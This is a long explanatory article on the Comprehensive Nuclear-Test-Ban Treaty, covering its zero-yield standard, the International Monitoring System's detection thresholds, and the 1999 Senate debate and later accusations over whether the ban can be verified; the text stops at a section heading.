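# Detection thresholds of the nuclear test-ban monitoring system and the debate over verifiability

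## What the treaty bans and how it is monitored

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear test explosions of every size, in every environment. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of instruments, the International Monitoring System (IMS), to detect any explosion that breaks the ban. The network reliably records explosions above a certain size wherever they happen, but it records smaller ones only in some places or not at all. The central technical dispute about the treaty is whether a ban on explosions of every size can rely on instruments that may miss the smallest ones. This was one of the issues when the United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

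Two earlier treaties restricted nuclear testing without banning it completely. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests above ground, under water and in space, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the physicians' movement IPPNW. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Verifying a cap mostly means measuring known explosions, while verifying a complete ban means detecting an explosion that somebody may have tried to hide and then showing what it was.

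The complete ban nearly failed at the last step. States negotiated the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, but the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without agreement. The United Nations General Assembly instead adopted the treaty by a vote on 10 September.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion

Under Article I of the treaty, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), each state undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The article sets no minimum yield, lists no environments and does not define an explosion.

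These omissions were deliberate. *Article I*, an American commentary on the clause hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that Washington decided at the outset not to seek a technical definition because it thought one unnecessary and probably troublesome. The negotiators did not list the environments in which tests are banned, to avoid confusion about loopholes. Much the same reasoning applies to yield, although the commentary does not say so. If the treaty had set a floor of one ton, for example, smaller explosions would have become legal, and each small test would have started a dispute over whether it was below the limit.

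The treaty has a zero-yield standard rather than a numerical limit. President Clinton proposed this standard in August 1995, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, interprets the negotiating record as showing that Article I covers all nuclear explosions, in line with his proposal. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the standard as requiring states to refrain from "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction". In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The assembly is supercritical if each fission leads on average to more than one further fission, so that the reaction grows, and subcritical if it leads to less than one, so that the reaction dies out.

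The "zero yield" standard therefore allows some release of nuclear energy. Reactors remain legal, as does laser fusion, in which beams ignite millimetre-sized pellets inside a vessel that contains the release. On the American reading, so do subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining reaction. The United States held 28 of these between 1997 and August 2014, according to another Congressional Research Service report, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A hydronuclear test, which goes slightly supercritical and releases a very small nuclear yield, violates the standard.

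The treaty draws its legal line at criticality, but distant instruments, such as a seismometer a thousand kilometres away, cannot distinguish an experiment just above that line from one just below it. This difficulty arose in 2019, when Robert Ashley, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, cast doubt on Russia's adherence to the standard. According to the Arms Control Association, when a reporter asked whether Russia was conducting such explosions, Ashley would say only that it had the "capability" to conduct very low-yield supercritical tests. Several states have that capability, which the treaty does not prohibit.

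The treaty does not ban preparing for a test either. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations because they found it unnecessary, hard to define and expensive to verify. The United States also wanted to remain able to resume testing if it left the treaty. The treaty does ban explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. China insisted on an exemption for much of the negotiation but won only a clause that lets a later review conference consider the matter and recommend a change by consensus. According to the American commentary, Article I does not cover the use of nuclear weapons in war.

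### Why the treaty is not in force

Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block its entry into force. These states are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and had a power or research reactor listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (CTBTO, 2023). A reactor served as a rough sign that a country could one day build a bomb.

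The treaty still needs ratification by nine states. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia, the ninth, ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said at the time that it would not test as long as the United States did not, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*.

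Outside this group, support is close to universal. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) gives the count after 7 July 2026 as 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Tonga added one to each total but is not among the nine. In a November 2026 interview with the journalist Elena Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, said he expected another ratification by early 2027 but did not name the country. There is less movement among the nine, which must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. *Diamnya lembaga-lembaga internasional tentang agresi terhadap Iran mempertanyakan kredibilitas mereka* (2026), from the Iranian agency ABNA, reports that Iran's ambassador told the CTBTO's member states the same month that attacks on Iranian nuclear sites could further delay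 entry into force.

In the meantime, voluntary moratoria restrain testing. States set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996 and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since. This restraint has looked less secure recently. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. As Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War, and later statements from the administration left it unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports that both the United States and Russia threatened late that year to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. By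 mid-November 2026 neither Washington nor Moscow had announced a nuclear explosion, and Floyd still described the global moratorium as in place. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, thought it too optimistic to rule out a resumption altogether.

Because the treaty is not in force, the body in Vienna is formally a preparatory commission, though it goes by the name CTBTO. It may already build and run the monitoring system, since Article IV requires the system to be ready on the day the treaty takes effect, but it may not send inspectors to a suspected test site until then. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring effort.

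### The four networks

The plan provides for 337 facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories). They use four technologies because explosions underground, in the sea and in the air leave different traces.

| Network | Facilities | What it senses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground, with data flowing to Vienna without interruption |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | The same waves, with data available on request |
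| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans: 6 stations with microphones in the water, 5 "T-phase" stations that pick it up as ground motion on land |
| Infrasound | 60 | Pressure waves in the air, too low in pitch for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air, and at 40 of the stations also radioactive noble gases |
| Laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the radionuclide stations |

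Seismic stations are the main means of detecting an underground test, and the signal reaches them within minutes. Only the radionuclide stations detect the radioactive material that shows an explosion was nuclear, but this gas or dust must first escape from the ground and be carried to a station by the wind, which can take days or weeks and may never happen.

CTBTO counted 307 certified facilities in July 2026, about 91 per cent of the number planned and the same as in February. A certified station may not be running. The hydroacoustic network did not reach full coverage until July 2026, after the repair that CTBTO announced in *HA08 North repaired*.

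The states that host the stations own and operate them under the authority of the CTBTO's secretariat. Russia has 32 of the 337 facilities. It certified the last of them in December 2023, a few weeks after it revoked its ratification, and according to Floyd it still sends their data to Vienna. Russian staff therefore run instruments that would help to detect a Russian test, but there are two safeguards. The stations have to authenticate their data by agreed procedures, and stations in many other countries would also detect a large explosion. The second safeguard is weaker for a very small explosion, because the signal may not carry far beyond the nearest stations.

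### From a station to the governments

If a device explodes in a tunnel, seismic waves spread through the Earth, and each primary station they reach sends its recording to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Computers there look for signals at different stations that could have come from one source, then calculate where and when the event happened. Pearce explains in *North Korea* that an event enters the first automatic list if at least two primary seismic stations detected it. Most of the entries are earthquakes, and some are mining blasts.

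That first list appears one hour behind real time. The centre meanwhile requests recordings from auxiliary stations and uses them for a second list, four hours behind, according to a conference poster by Qorbani. A third list, which includes data that arrived late, is ready within six hours. All processing up to this point is automatic, according to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. Analysts then review the result and correct errors, such as a signal the software has attached to the wrong event. The events that remain go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which has accumulated some 760,000 events over 25 years, or more than 80 a day.

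When North Korea announced a nuclear test on 25 May 2009, the CTBTO sent member states a first location, time, depth and magnitude at 02:24 GMT, without waiting for analysts. According to Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*, it sent updates within two and four hours and held a technical briefing later that morning.

Governments, not the data centre, judge whether a state has broken the treaty. Article IV obliges the secretariat to process, analyse and report on the data, and to give all parties both the raw recordings and the finished products. Once the treaty is in force, governments will judge compliance together in a Conference of all the parties, which decides matters of substance by consensus if it can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Until then, each government draws its own conclusion from the same data. A finding of cheating will therefore always be partly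 political, however good the seismology, and a government that has to persuade others will need stronger evidence than a small signal at two stations.

### Detecting an event and knowing what it was

Most of the later argument depends on four terms. Yield is the energy a device releases. Magnitude describes the waves that reach the instruments. The most relevant kind here is body-wave magnitude (mb), which seismologists calculate from the size of short-period waves that have travelled through the Earth's interior. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional unit means waves ten times as large. The same yield can produce different magnitudes, because hard rock transmits more of the energy than loose, dry ground does.

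The detection threshold is the smallest event a network records with a stated probability at a given place. A network that records nine out of ten events of some magnitude beneath one test site may record fewer beneath another, and it will still record a few smaller events. The identification threshold is the smallest event whose cause an analyst can establish with confidence. It is usually higher, because determining the cause of an event is harder than detecting it.

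Two small events on 22 June 2020 illustrate the difference between detecting an event and identifying its cause. They happened 12 seconds apart in western China, and the IMS detected and located both. But CTBTO (2026) told journalists that its data alone could not establish their cause with confidence, because both were far below roughly 500 tons of TNT, the size at which the system can currently start to identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test.

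Every day, after analysts finish their review, software compares each event in the bulletin with standard criteria and screens out those that look natural or non-nuclear. In the 25-year statistics of Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, it screens out 32 per cent of events. It does not consider another 35 per cent, because their magnitude is below 3.5, and for 19 per cent the data are insufficient. The remaining 14 per cent are tested but not screened out, which means only that the criteria could not exclude them. For more than half of the events, then, the network detects something but the automatic screening cannot indicate what it was. Nearly all of these must be small earthquakes and quarry blasts, but a small nuclear test would initially fall into the same group.

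### What states see with their own instruments

Governments supplement the IMS with their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. The treaty expressly allows this as long as they respect international law, and it forbids other parties to interfere. The best-known American example is the Air Force Technical Applications Center, an intelligence body that looks for nuclear explosions.

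An annex to the treaty fixes the locations of the IMS stations, and every signatory receives their data. With national means, a government can place its own sensors near the test sites that worry it and may keep the results secret. It can probably detect more at those sites this way, but others cannot easily check an accusation that rests on secret evidence. When people disagree about whether the ban is verifiable, one is sometimes considering only the IMS while another is considering everything the United States can use to monitor compliance.

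The United States continues its own work on detecting nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported on 1 October 2026 that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test, in which a large cavity around the device muffles the seismic waves. The aim was to get better at detecting such tests, which China is accused of conducting in secret.

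## The case that the ban cannot be verified

The best-known case against the treaty's verifiability was made in the United States Senate in October 1999. President Clinton had signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. For two years the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, prevented the Senate from debating or voting on it, while Democrats demanded a vote. Lott offered a vote on 30 September 1999, and the Democrats accepted the next day after negotiating an extra week and more hours of debate.

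The Democrats had misjudged the numbers. *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (Sykes 2000) reports that the staffs of two Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Paul Coverdell, had worked in secret for months on briefing books against the treaty. The White House did little to promote it until a few days before the hearings. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who had helped negotiate an earlier test-ban treaty, supported this one.

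The Armed Services Committee heard witnesses on 5, 6 and 7 October, and the Foreign Relations Committee held one day-long hearing. The full Senate debated the treaty on 8, 12 and 13 October. When defeat looked likely, Clinton asked for a postponement. On the final day of debate, the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, said that more than 51 senators had signed a letter in favour of delay (Congressional Record, 1999). Leading opponents wanted a clear rejection instead. They argued that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join, so shelving the treaty would leave the United States bound by it. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, short of the 67 votes needed for approval.

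### The stockpile objection

Some of the treaty's most prominent critics put another objection ahead of verification. Six former Secretaries of Defense, among them James Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Dick Cheney, wrote to the Senate leaders that the "one dominant, inescapable result" of ratification would be a decline in confidence in American nuclear weapons. They raised verification only near the end of the letter, which appears in the Congressional Record for 6 October.

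The former secretaries reasoned that a warhead has thousands of parts, and that its radioactive materials decay and alter the parts around them. Designers had expected American warheads to last about 20 years, and until 1992 the country kept testing new designs to replace the old ones. About a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that appeared after deployment. Through its Stockpile Stewardship Program, the Department of Energy hoped to replace these tests with computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments. The former secretaries expected the programme to take at least ten years to mature, and they doubted that anyone could know whether to trust it without checking it against nuclear tests. Even Defense Secretary William Cohen, who supported the treaty, told the Armed Services Committee that he would not support it without the programme.

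Opponents also said a ban would prevent engineers from adding modern safety features to older warheads. They doubted it would stop the spread of nuclear weapons, since a state such as North Korea or Iraq could build a crude bomb without testing it.

The worry about the stockpile made the worry about verification more serious. Senator Bob Smith of New Hampshire, who chaired the subcommittee that oversees the arsenal, argued in the Congressional Record on 12 October that the United States had better weapons than its rivals and would gradually lose its lead if it stopped testing while they secretly continued. On this view, undetected cheating does harm even if the cheater learns little from each test, because the side that complies loses something by not testing. Sykes thought both objections were proxies for a larger disagreement about what best protects the country and prevents nuclear war.

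### The argument from verification

Kyl, of Arizona, opened the debate for the opponents on 8 October and called the treaty "totally unverifiable". He did not mean that verification had to be perfect. According to the Congressional Record, he said that effective verification requires high confidence that militarily significant cheating will come to light in time. His argument was that the treaty could not meet even this standard. No senator set the whole case out step by step, but the speeches and letters together amount to this:

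1. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, down to zero yield.
2. Below some yield, neither the IMS nor American instruments can detect a test and show what it was.
3. Tests below that yield are useful to a weapons programme.
4. Rivals will carry out such tests while the United States keeps to the ban.
5. Evidence of a violation will rarely be strong enough to force a response that hurts the violator.

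If all five are true, the treaty restrains the United States and leaves its rivals free to test at small yields.

Senator Larry Craig of Idaho, an opponent of the treaty, said that previous administrations had sought agreements that allowed explosions below a threshold, because nobody could verify a ban on smaller ones. Smith said that no president before Clinton had proposed a ban that was both permanent and at zero yield. Kyl added that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so another state might adopt a looser reading and carry out hydronuclear tests, which can release less energy than four pounds of high explosive. If the United States caught it, that state could call the test legal and cite earlier drafts that had allowed low-yield "permitted experiments". This legal argument is weak, because those drafts date from before Clinton proposed the zero-yield standard. Kyl's prediction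 that a state under suspicion would argue about definitions is more plausible.

Kyl said that the United States could not confidently detect and identify tests of one kiloton or less. He said a one-kiloton explosion was about 500 times as large as the bomb that destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. John Warner of Virginia, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said Cohen had confirmed in testimony that low-yield tests could escape detection. Supporters did not deny this. Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota answered "Yes; so what?" to his own question of whether the country had difficulty detecting very small explosions.

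There was more disagreement about where the detection limit lies. The IMS was supposed to detect explosions of one kiloton everywhere, and monitoring can detect smaller ones in many places. Christopher Ford, who was a Senate staff member at the time of the vote and still shares the opponents' concerns, acknowledges this in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026). He cites a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study that put the limit at roughly 100 tons in hard rock in many parts of the world.

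Kyl replied that such figures apply only to a state that does not try to hide its test. He said a state could make a 1,000-ton explosion look like one of 14 tons by decoupling it. It could also tow a device to sea on a barge and set it off there, and nobody could prove whose it was. An inspection might settle the matter, but Warner pointed out that the United States would first need the approval of 30 nations.

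The argument then depends on the military value of small tests. Kyl called any test militarily significant if it helps a state maintain its weapons or develop better ones. Almost any experiment that goes slightly supercritical would meet this definition, because the state would learn something from it, so a verification standard based on the definition is hardly different from a demand to detect everything. Kyl conceded that American tests of new designs had generally needed between 1 and 10 kilotons to prove that a design worked. He was willing to assume that other countries would also need more than a kiloton for a new design, and he argued that decoupling could hide tests of that size. He claimed that hydronuclear tests had other uses, such as improving the understanding of weapons physics, checking existing warheads and giving scientists and engineers practice.

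John Vessey, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave this part of the case some indirect support. He wrote to Warner that the United States could keep its arsenal modern with very few tests, probably of relatively low yield, because computer modelling had reduced the need for large ones. He added that the same technology was available to everyone. If he was right, small tests could also serve Russia. But he named no yield, and a yield that seems low to someone used to tests of many kilotons may still be large enough for the IMS to record.

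Former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wrote on 13 October that he did not see how supporters could be so sure, "in an age of rapidly exploding technology", that tests too small to verify could not matter. He did not claim to know that small tests were valuable. Warner stated the rule behind this attitude when he said that the Senate should not ratify while there was reasonable doubt about whether the treaty served the national interest. Under that rule, opponents hardly need to prove that small tests matter, because uncertainty is enough. The rule is demanding, though, and it is applied only to the treaty, even though a world without the treaty also has uncertain dangers, including more testing by others.

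Opponents of the treaty argued that rivals might use the gap or already had. The former Defense Secretaries wrote that "the likelihood of cheating is high". Kyl thought it quite possible that Russia and China had been testing in secret for seven years, and he pointed to their poor record on other arms control commitments. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, spoke of their "clandestine nuclear testing programs" as an established fact. The public evidence was much weaker, consisting mainly of newspaper reports of intelligence officials' suspicions.

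C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, made a more careful version of this argument. He told the Senate that if the United States kept strictly to zero yield while other nations experimented up to the limit of detection, it would be at "an intolerable disadvantage". Opponents quoted the sentence repeatedly. However, it is conditional, and Robinson's name is on a list of the treaty's supporters that Senator Joseph Biden put into the record.

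Richard Lugar of Indiana, a Republican whom both parties respected on foreign affairs, was especially troubled by the last step, the response to a suspicious event. According to Senator Slade Gorton's summary of his objections, Lugar thought that states did not agree on which tests were allowed, that arranging an inspection would be cumbersome, and that the treaty "simply has no teeth". Lugar argued that the treaty answered an illegal test with possible sanctions, which a country determined to have nuclear weapons would usually accept. His opposition was influential, and an article in the Congressional Record for 12 October called it the "kiss-of-death" for the treaty.

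Kissinger had a similar worry about the United States' right to leave the treaty if its supreme interests were at stake. He doubted that a president would break up a worldwide agreement over a few ambiguous tests, or that anyone could show that, say, one Iranian test threatened the survival of the United States. Even if the IMS recorded a test perfectly, governments would still have to agree on an effective penalty.

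### The CIA assessment of 1999

On 3 October, three days after Lott offered the vote, a front-page story in the Washington Post gave the opponents new material. *CIA Is Unable to Precisely Track Testing* (Suro, 1999) reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The agency had reviewed its abilities because of recent Russian activity, including two events in September at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Officials said either might have been a nuclear explosion. Satellites had repeatedly detected the kind of work there that usually comes before and after a small test, but seismic sensors and other equipment had not gathered enough data to show what happened in between.

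Russia said that it had used only conventional explosives. Its president, Boris Yeltsin, had promised in 1997 to conduct only subcritical tests, and preparations for one of these can look much like preparations for a nuclear test. Some intelligence officials believed that Russia had broken the promise repeatedly, and according to a military intelligence assessment circulating in the Pentagon, Russia was testing in granite caverns to develop a new low-yield weapon. The CIA said that it lacked conclusive data either way and could not tell whether Russia was conducting nuclear tests. Officials described this as a refinement of the agency's earlier position rather than a dramatic change.

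Senators soon disagreed about the status of the assessment. Dorgan told the Senate on 6 October that the newspaper was wrong. He said he had spoken to the director of the CIA and that there was no new assessment or report. Warner said the same day that his committee had heard new information in closed session, and that the intelligence agencies had decided on their own initiative to prepare an updated estimate, due around the end of the year. Both may have been right, since the CIA could have briefed congressional staff on a new judgement without having produced a finished document. The senators voted before the estimate was ready.

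Much of the evidence that would have settled the matter was secret. According to Sykes, the only witness who testified specifically about verification was General John Gordon, the deputy director of the CIA, and he testified in closed session. The satellite images and the Pentagon assessment were also secret.

Outsiders had access to the seismic record, and Sykes used it to limit how large any explosion could have been. The Washington Times had dated the two events to 8 and 23 September. Norwegian seismologists monitoring Novaya Zemlya on 23 September detected nothing, despite a very low detection threshold of magnitude 1.84. Sykes calculated that any explosion that day must have been smaller than about one ton if it was not muffled, and was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons even if it was. He argued that Russia could learn nothing from such a test that it could not learn from a legal subcritical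 one. He also noted that the test site itself has no granite, which counts against the cavern story.

Sykes had good reason to distrust the CIA. In August 1997 it had issued an urgent alert that Russia had probably tested a weapon, but in November it had to accept that the seismic event was almost certainly not nuclear. The open evidence makes a sizeable test on 23 September 1999 very unlikely, but it cannot show whether Russia kept its zero-yield promise, because a hydronuclear test would easily fall below the one-ton ceiling that Sykes calculated.

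### The case since 2019

Twenty years later, American officials began to accuse Russia publicly. Ford, who by then had a senior post in the State Department, writes that in 2019 and 2020 the United States stated its assessment that Russia was conducting small tests with a nuclear yield. Robert Ashley, the intelligence chief who would say only that Russia was capable of such tests, also said in May 2019 that Russia and China had watered down a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers that would have affirmed a uniform understanding of zero-yield testing. If they did, Kyl's suspicion that others might read the ban more loosely seems more plausible than it did in 1999.

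The State Department made a weaker claim about China, saying in its 2020 compliance report only that China's activities raised concerns about its adherence to the zero-yield standard. It publicly cited extensive digging at the Lop Nur test site, the use of steel chambers built to contain explosions, and frequent interruptions in the data that Chinese IMS stations send to Vienna. These are grounds for suspicion rather than evidence of an explosion. A classified annex contained further information.

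In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, relayed a CIA judgement that both Russia and China had carried out supercritical tests. In 1999 the CIA had said it could not tell. The intelligence behind the new judgement is secret, so outsiders cannot examine why the agency's assessment changed. In February 2026 State Department officials accused China of a specific explosion on 22 June 2020. Russia and China deny testing.

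Ford, who has seen some of the intelligence, defended these claims in a March 2026 essay. He finds them "highly credible", although he grants that the seismic data do not give much clarity. He notes that the officials had spoken of Chinese preparations for larger tests, and that they could have learned of those only from unpublished intelligence. He also thinks the warnings of 2019 and 2020 make the present claims more believable.

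The officials' consistency does not amount to independent confirmation, because Ford's own account of his career shows that the others had worked for him. Thomas DiNanno, who made the accusation in 2026, once reported to Ford, and the two helped prepare the 2020 report. Christopher Yeaw, who added details about the alleged explosion, had earlier run an office under Ford. The same group of officials has therefore held the same view for years. They may be right, and their access to secret material is a reason to take them seriously, but someone without that access largely has to trust them.

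If American intelligence has detected very small Russian and Chinese tests, as the newer claims hold, then Kyl was too pessimistic about what the United States can find out. But the government has not published proof that would persuade a doubter, which is the difficulty Lugar and Kissinger foresaw.

The treaty's Senate opponents in 1999 wanted the United States to stay out so that it could test if it ever needed to. Ford wants it to begin small tests with a nuclear yield, until its rivals convince it that they have stopped. He says that there "may be useful things to be learned" even from extremely small tests, and that the alternative is to hold back while adversaries advance. His proposal needs stronger evidence than the 1999 vote did. The case for rejecting the treaty required only that Russia could cheat undetected, but matching Russian and Chinese tests makes sense only if those tests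 are taking place, and the evidence for that is mostly secret.

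## The case that the ban can be verified well enough

Supporters of the treaty did not claim that monitoring would catch every nuclear explosion. Harry Reid of Nevada, where the United States carried out most of its tests, told the Senate on 12 October 1999 that very small tests and decoupled ones might escape detection. He also agreed with Kyl that a country could set off a device at sea without being identified (Congressional Record, 1999). He still supported the treaty because, he said, a country could hardly build a new arsenal that way, and the United States was "much, much, much better off" with the treaty than without it.

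In July 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) quoted President Clinton calling the agreement "a verifiable treaty". Sykes reports that his administration's standard, set out in a presidential directive, was a system that could identify explosions of about a few kilotons in broad areas of the globe, and show who was responsible, even if the tester tried to hide them. That goal left a range of banned explosions that the government did not expect to catch reliably. The two sides disagreed about how wide that range is and whether it matters.

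The senators, officials and scientists who supported the treaty made their points separately, as its opponents did. Their case amounts to this:

1. Nobody can verify an arms control treaty perfectly, so the test is whether the United States is safer with this one than without it.
2. Tests that would change the military balance are large enough for monitoring to catch.
3. A state that wants to hide a test must succeed at every step of the concealment, and it usually needs several tests.
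4. The treaty gives the United States stations and inspections that it would otherwise lack.
5. If the Senate rejects the treaty, other states can still carry out the same small tests, and they can do so legally.

The case for the treaty mixes two arguments. One is that a ban some states occasionally break is better than no ban, so a senator who thought the monitoring was poor could still vote for the treaty. Most supporters went further and said that monitoring would detect any test worth worrying about, which is harder to establish.

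### With the treaty or without it

Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, led the debate for the supporters. After Kyl's opening speech on 8 October, he told his colleagues to ask which vote would leave the country better off. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, one of the few Republicans in favour, called the choice a balance of risks. According to the Congressional Record for that day, he described verification as "reasonably effective", though it would miss some low-yield tests. He thought this risk was small compared with the risk of more testing by India and Pakistan, which had both tested in 1998.

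Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had made the same point more sharply to the Foreign Relations Committee the day before: "With no treaty, other countries can test without cheating, and without limit." Rejecting the treaty would not make the small Russian tests that Kyl feared any easier to detect.

Albright's argument leaves out the opponents' complaint that the treaty would stop the United States from testing too. If Russia is going to test secretly anyway, a senator might want the United States to stay free to test as well. Supporters answered that the country was giving up little, because it had already stopped testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, and a halt on all sides would help preserve its large lead over its rivals. On 8 October, the directors of the three weapons laboratories said in a statement that they were confident of maintaining the deterrent without nuclear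 tests, provided that the government fully funded the Stockpile Stewardship Program. They added that nobody could guarantee this indefinitely. Biden put their statement into the Congressional Record.

Max Cleland of Georgia argued that the treaty did not have to be perfect. In remarks that the Congressional Record printed on 14 October, the day after the vote, he quoted President Kennedy's defence of the partial ban in 1963. Kennedy granted that secret violations were possible but thought the gains slight compared with the cost and the danger of discovery. The Senate approved that treaty by 80 to 19. It is not a close precedent, however, because it left underground testing legal. A state that wanted to test therefore had little reason to cheat, whereas a complete ban leaves it no legal way to test.

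Specter doubted that more evidence would settle the matter. He had sat through a five-hour secret briefing, and Warner had told Republican senators that the record was adequate for a vote against the treaty. When Specter asked whether it was also adequate for a vote in favour, Warner said it was, depending on how one looked at the evidence.

### Which tests would matter

The physicist Sidney Drell testified that the United States would be able to monitor testing that might undercut its security, and to do so in time to respond. This is close to the standard of effective verification that Kyl himself accepted, but Kyl counted as significant any test that helps a state maintain or improve its weapons, while Drell counted only those that could make the United States less secure.

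A country that wants to put several warheads on one missile needs much lighter warheads, and Biden told the Senate that it could develop them only with tests that are detectable "beyond anybody's doubt". His example was China, which by his count then had about 18 weapons that could threaten the United States. He said American intelligence agencies agreed that they could detect the testing China would need for such missiles, and that rejecting the treaty would give China a "green light". The example helps his case because it involves an unusually demanding kind of weapon, but it does not rebut Kyl's point that very small tests can help a state check its existing warheads and keep its scientists in practice.

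Richard Garwin, another physicist who testified, conceded that nobody could be certain that a state had not tested somewhere between zero and 10 kilotons. He said experts had studied the value of such tests to a weapons programme and found it minimal. He was discussing thermonuclear weapons, which he thought a state could hardly trust without tests of about 10 kilotons. He added that a newer nuclear state might want a 5-kiloton fission weapon. Sykes argued that the government's goal of identifying explosions of a few kilotons would also cover a test of that size.

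### What a secret tester would have to get right

A state that wants to hide a test of several kilotons has to muffle it in an underground cavity, and Sykes described the work involved as a "verification gauntlet". The state has to dig a huge cavity at depth and dispose of the rock or brine unnoticed. The cavity must remain stable and contain the radioactive gas. The explosion must not visibly disturb the ground above or send out seismic waves large enough for a network to detect. The test is also of little use without good measurements, but specialised equipment at the site could reveal the test.

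To illustrate this argument with invented numbers, suppose a state must hide the digging, contain the gas, leave the surface undisturbed and keep the seismic signal small, and has an 80 per cent chance of success at each. If the chances are independent, it would hide a single test about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all of a series of three only about 7 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance at each step, those figures rise to 81 and 54 per cent. The argument is therefore strong only if every step is a serious obstacle. A state might also reuse its cavity and learn from earlier tests, which would make later ones easier to hide.

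In a joint statement of 6 October 1999, which Sykes quotes, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America said that concealing a test was credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only for yields up to a few kilotons. They added that no country could rely on hiding a whole programme of tests, even at low yields. This is less reassuring about Russia than about most countries, because Russia had that experience and was one of the countries the ban's opponents worried about most.

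A tester would also find it hard to judge its chances of escaping detection. It could use the background noise at IMS stations to estimate how large an explosion they would miss, but Sykes pointed out that many other seismic stations exist and that the tester might not know about all of them. When India tested in 1998, the most sensitive coverage came from a station at Nilore, Pakistan, which is not part of the IMS.

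The argument's main weakness is that noticing one of these steps does not prove that a test took place. Satellites may spot preparations without showing whether a nuclear explosion followed, as the CIA found at Novaya Zemlya in 1999. Preparations are legal, so a state that fails to conceal them could still avoid being found in violation of the treaty.

### What the treaty adds

Supporters also saw the treaty as a cheap way to improve monitoring. The United States would pay about a quarter of the cost of the IMS and receive data from stations inside Russia, China and Iran, where it could not easily place its own. Sykes quotes Ralph Alewine, who ran the Defense Department's nuclear treaty programme, as saying, "We're buying into a big system at 25 cents on the dollar." Once the treaty was in force, the United States could request an on-site inspection.

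States have built most of the promised stations even though the United States has not ratified the treaty, and the United States receives the data as a signatory. Opponents could fairly say that it got most of this benefit without giving up its right to test. But the arrangement depends on other countries' continued cooperation, and Sykes warned that several might stop exchanging data if Congress cut off the American share of the funding. Inspections remain unavailable because the treaty is not in force.

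Clinton had also announced six safeguards in August 1995, and Biden proposed on 12 October that the Senate make them binding conditions of its approval. Biden (1999) explained in *Amendment to the CTBT on the Advice and Consent of the Senate* that a condition in the Senate's resolution binds later presidents, unlike a president's statement of policy. Two of the safeguards concerned monitoring. They committed the United States to continue research to improve it and to keep developing its intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. The others were meant to protect the American stockpile, and the last required the president to leave the treaty if he decided that testing was necessary to keep the weapons safe and reliable. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the chiefs supported ratification with this package.

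None of the six safeguards specified what the United States would do if it caught another country cheating. A president could withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice, but Kissinger doubted that any president would do so over a few ambiguous tests.

### Disagreement inside the government

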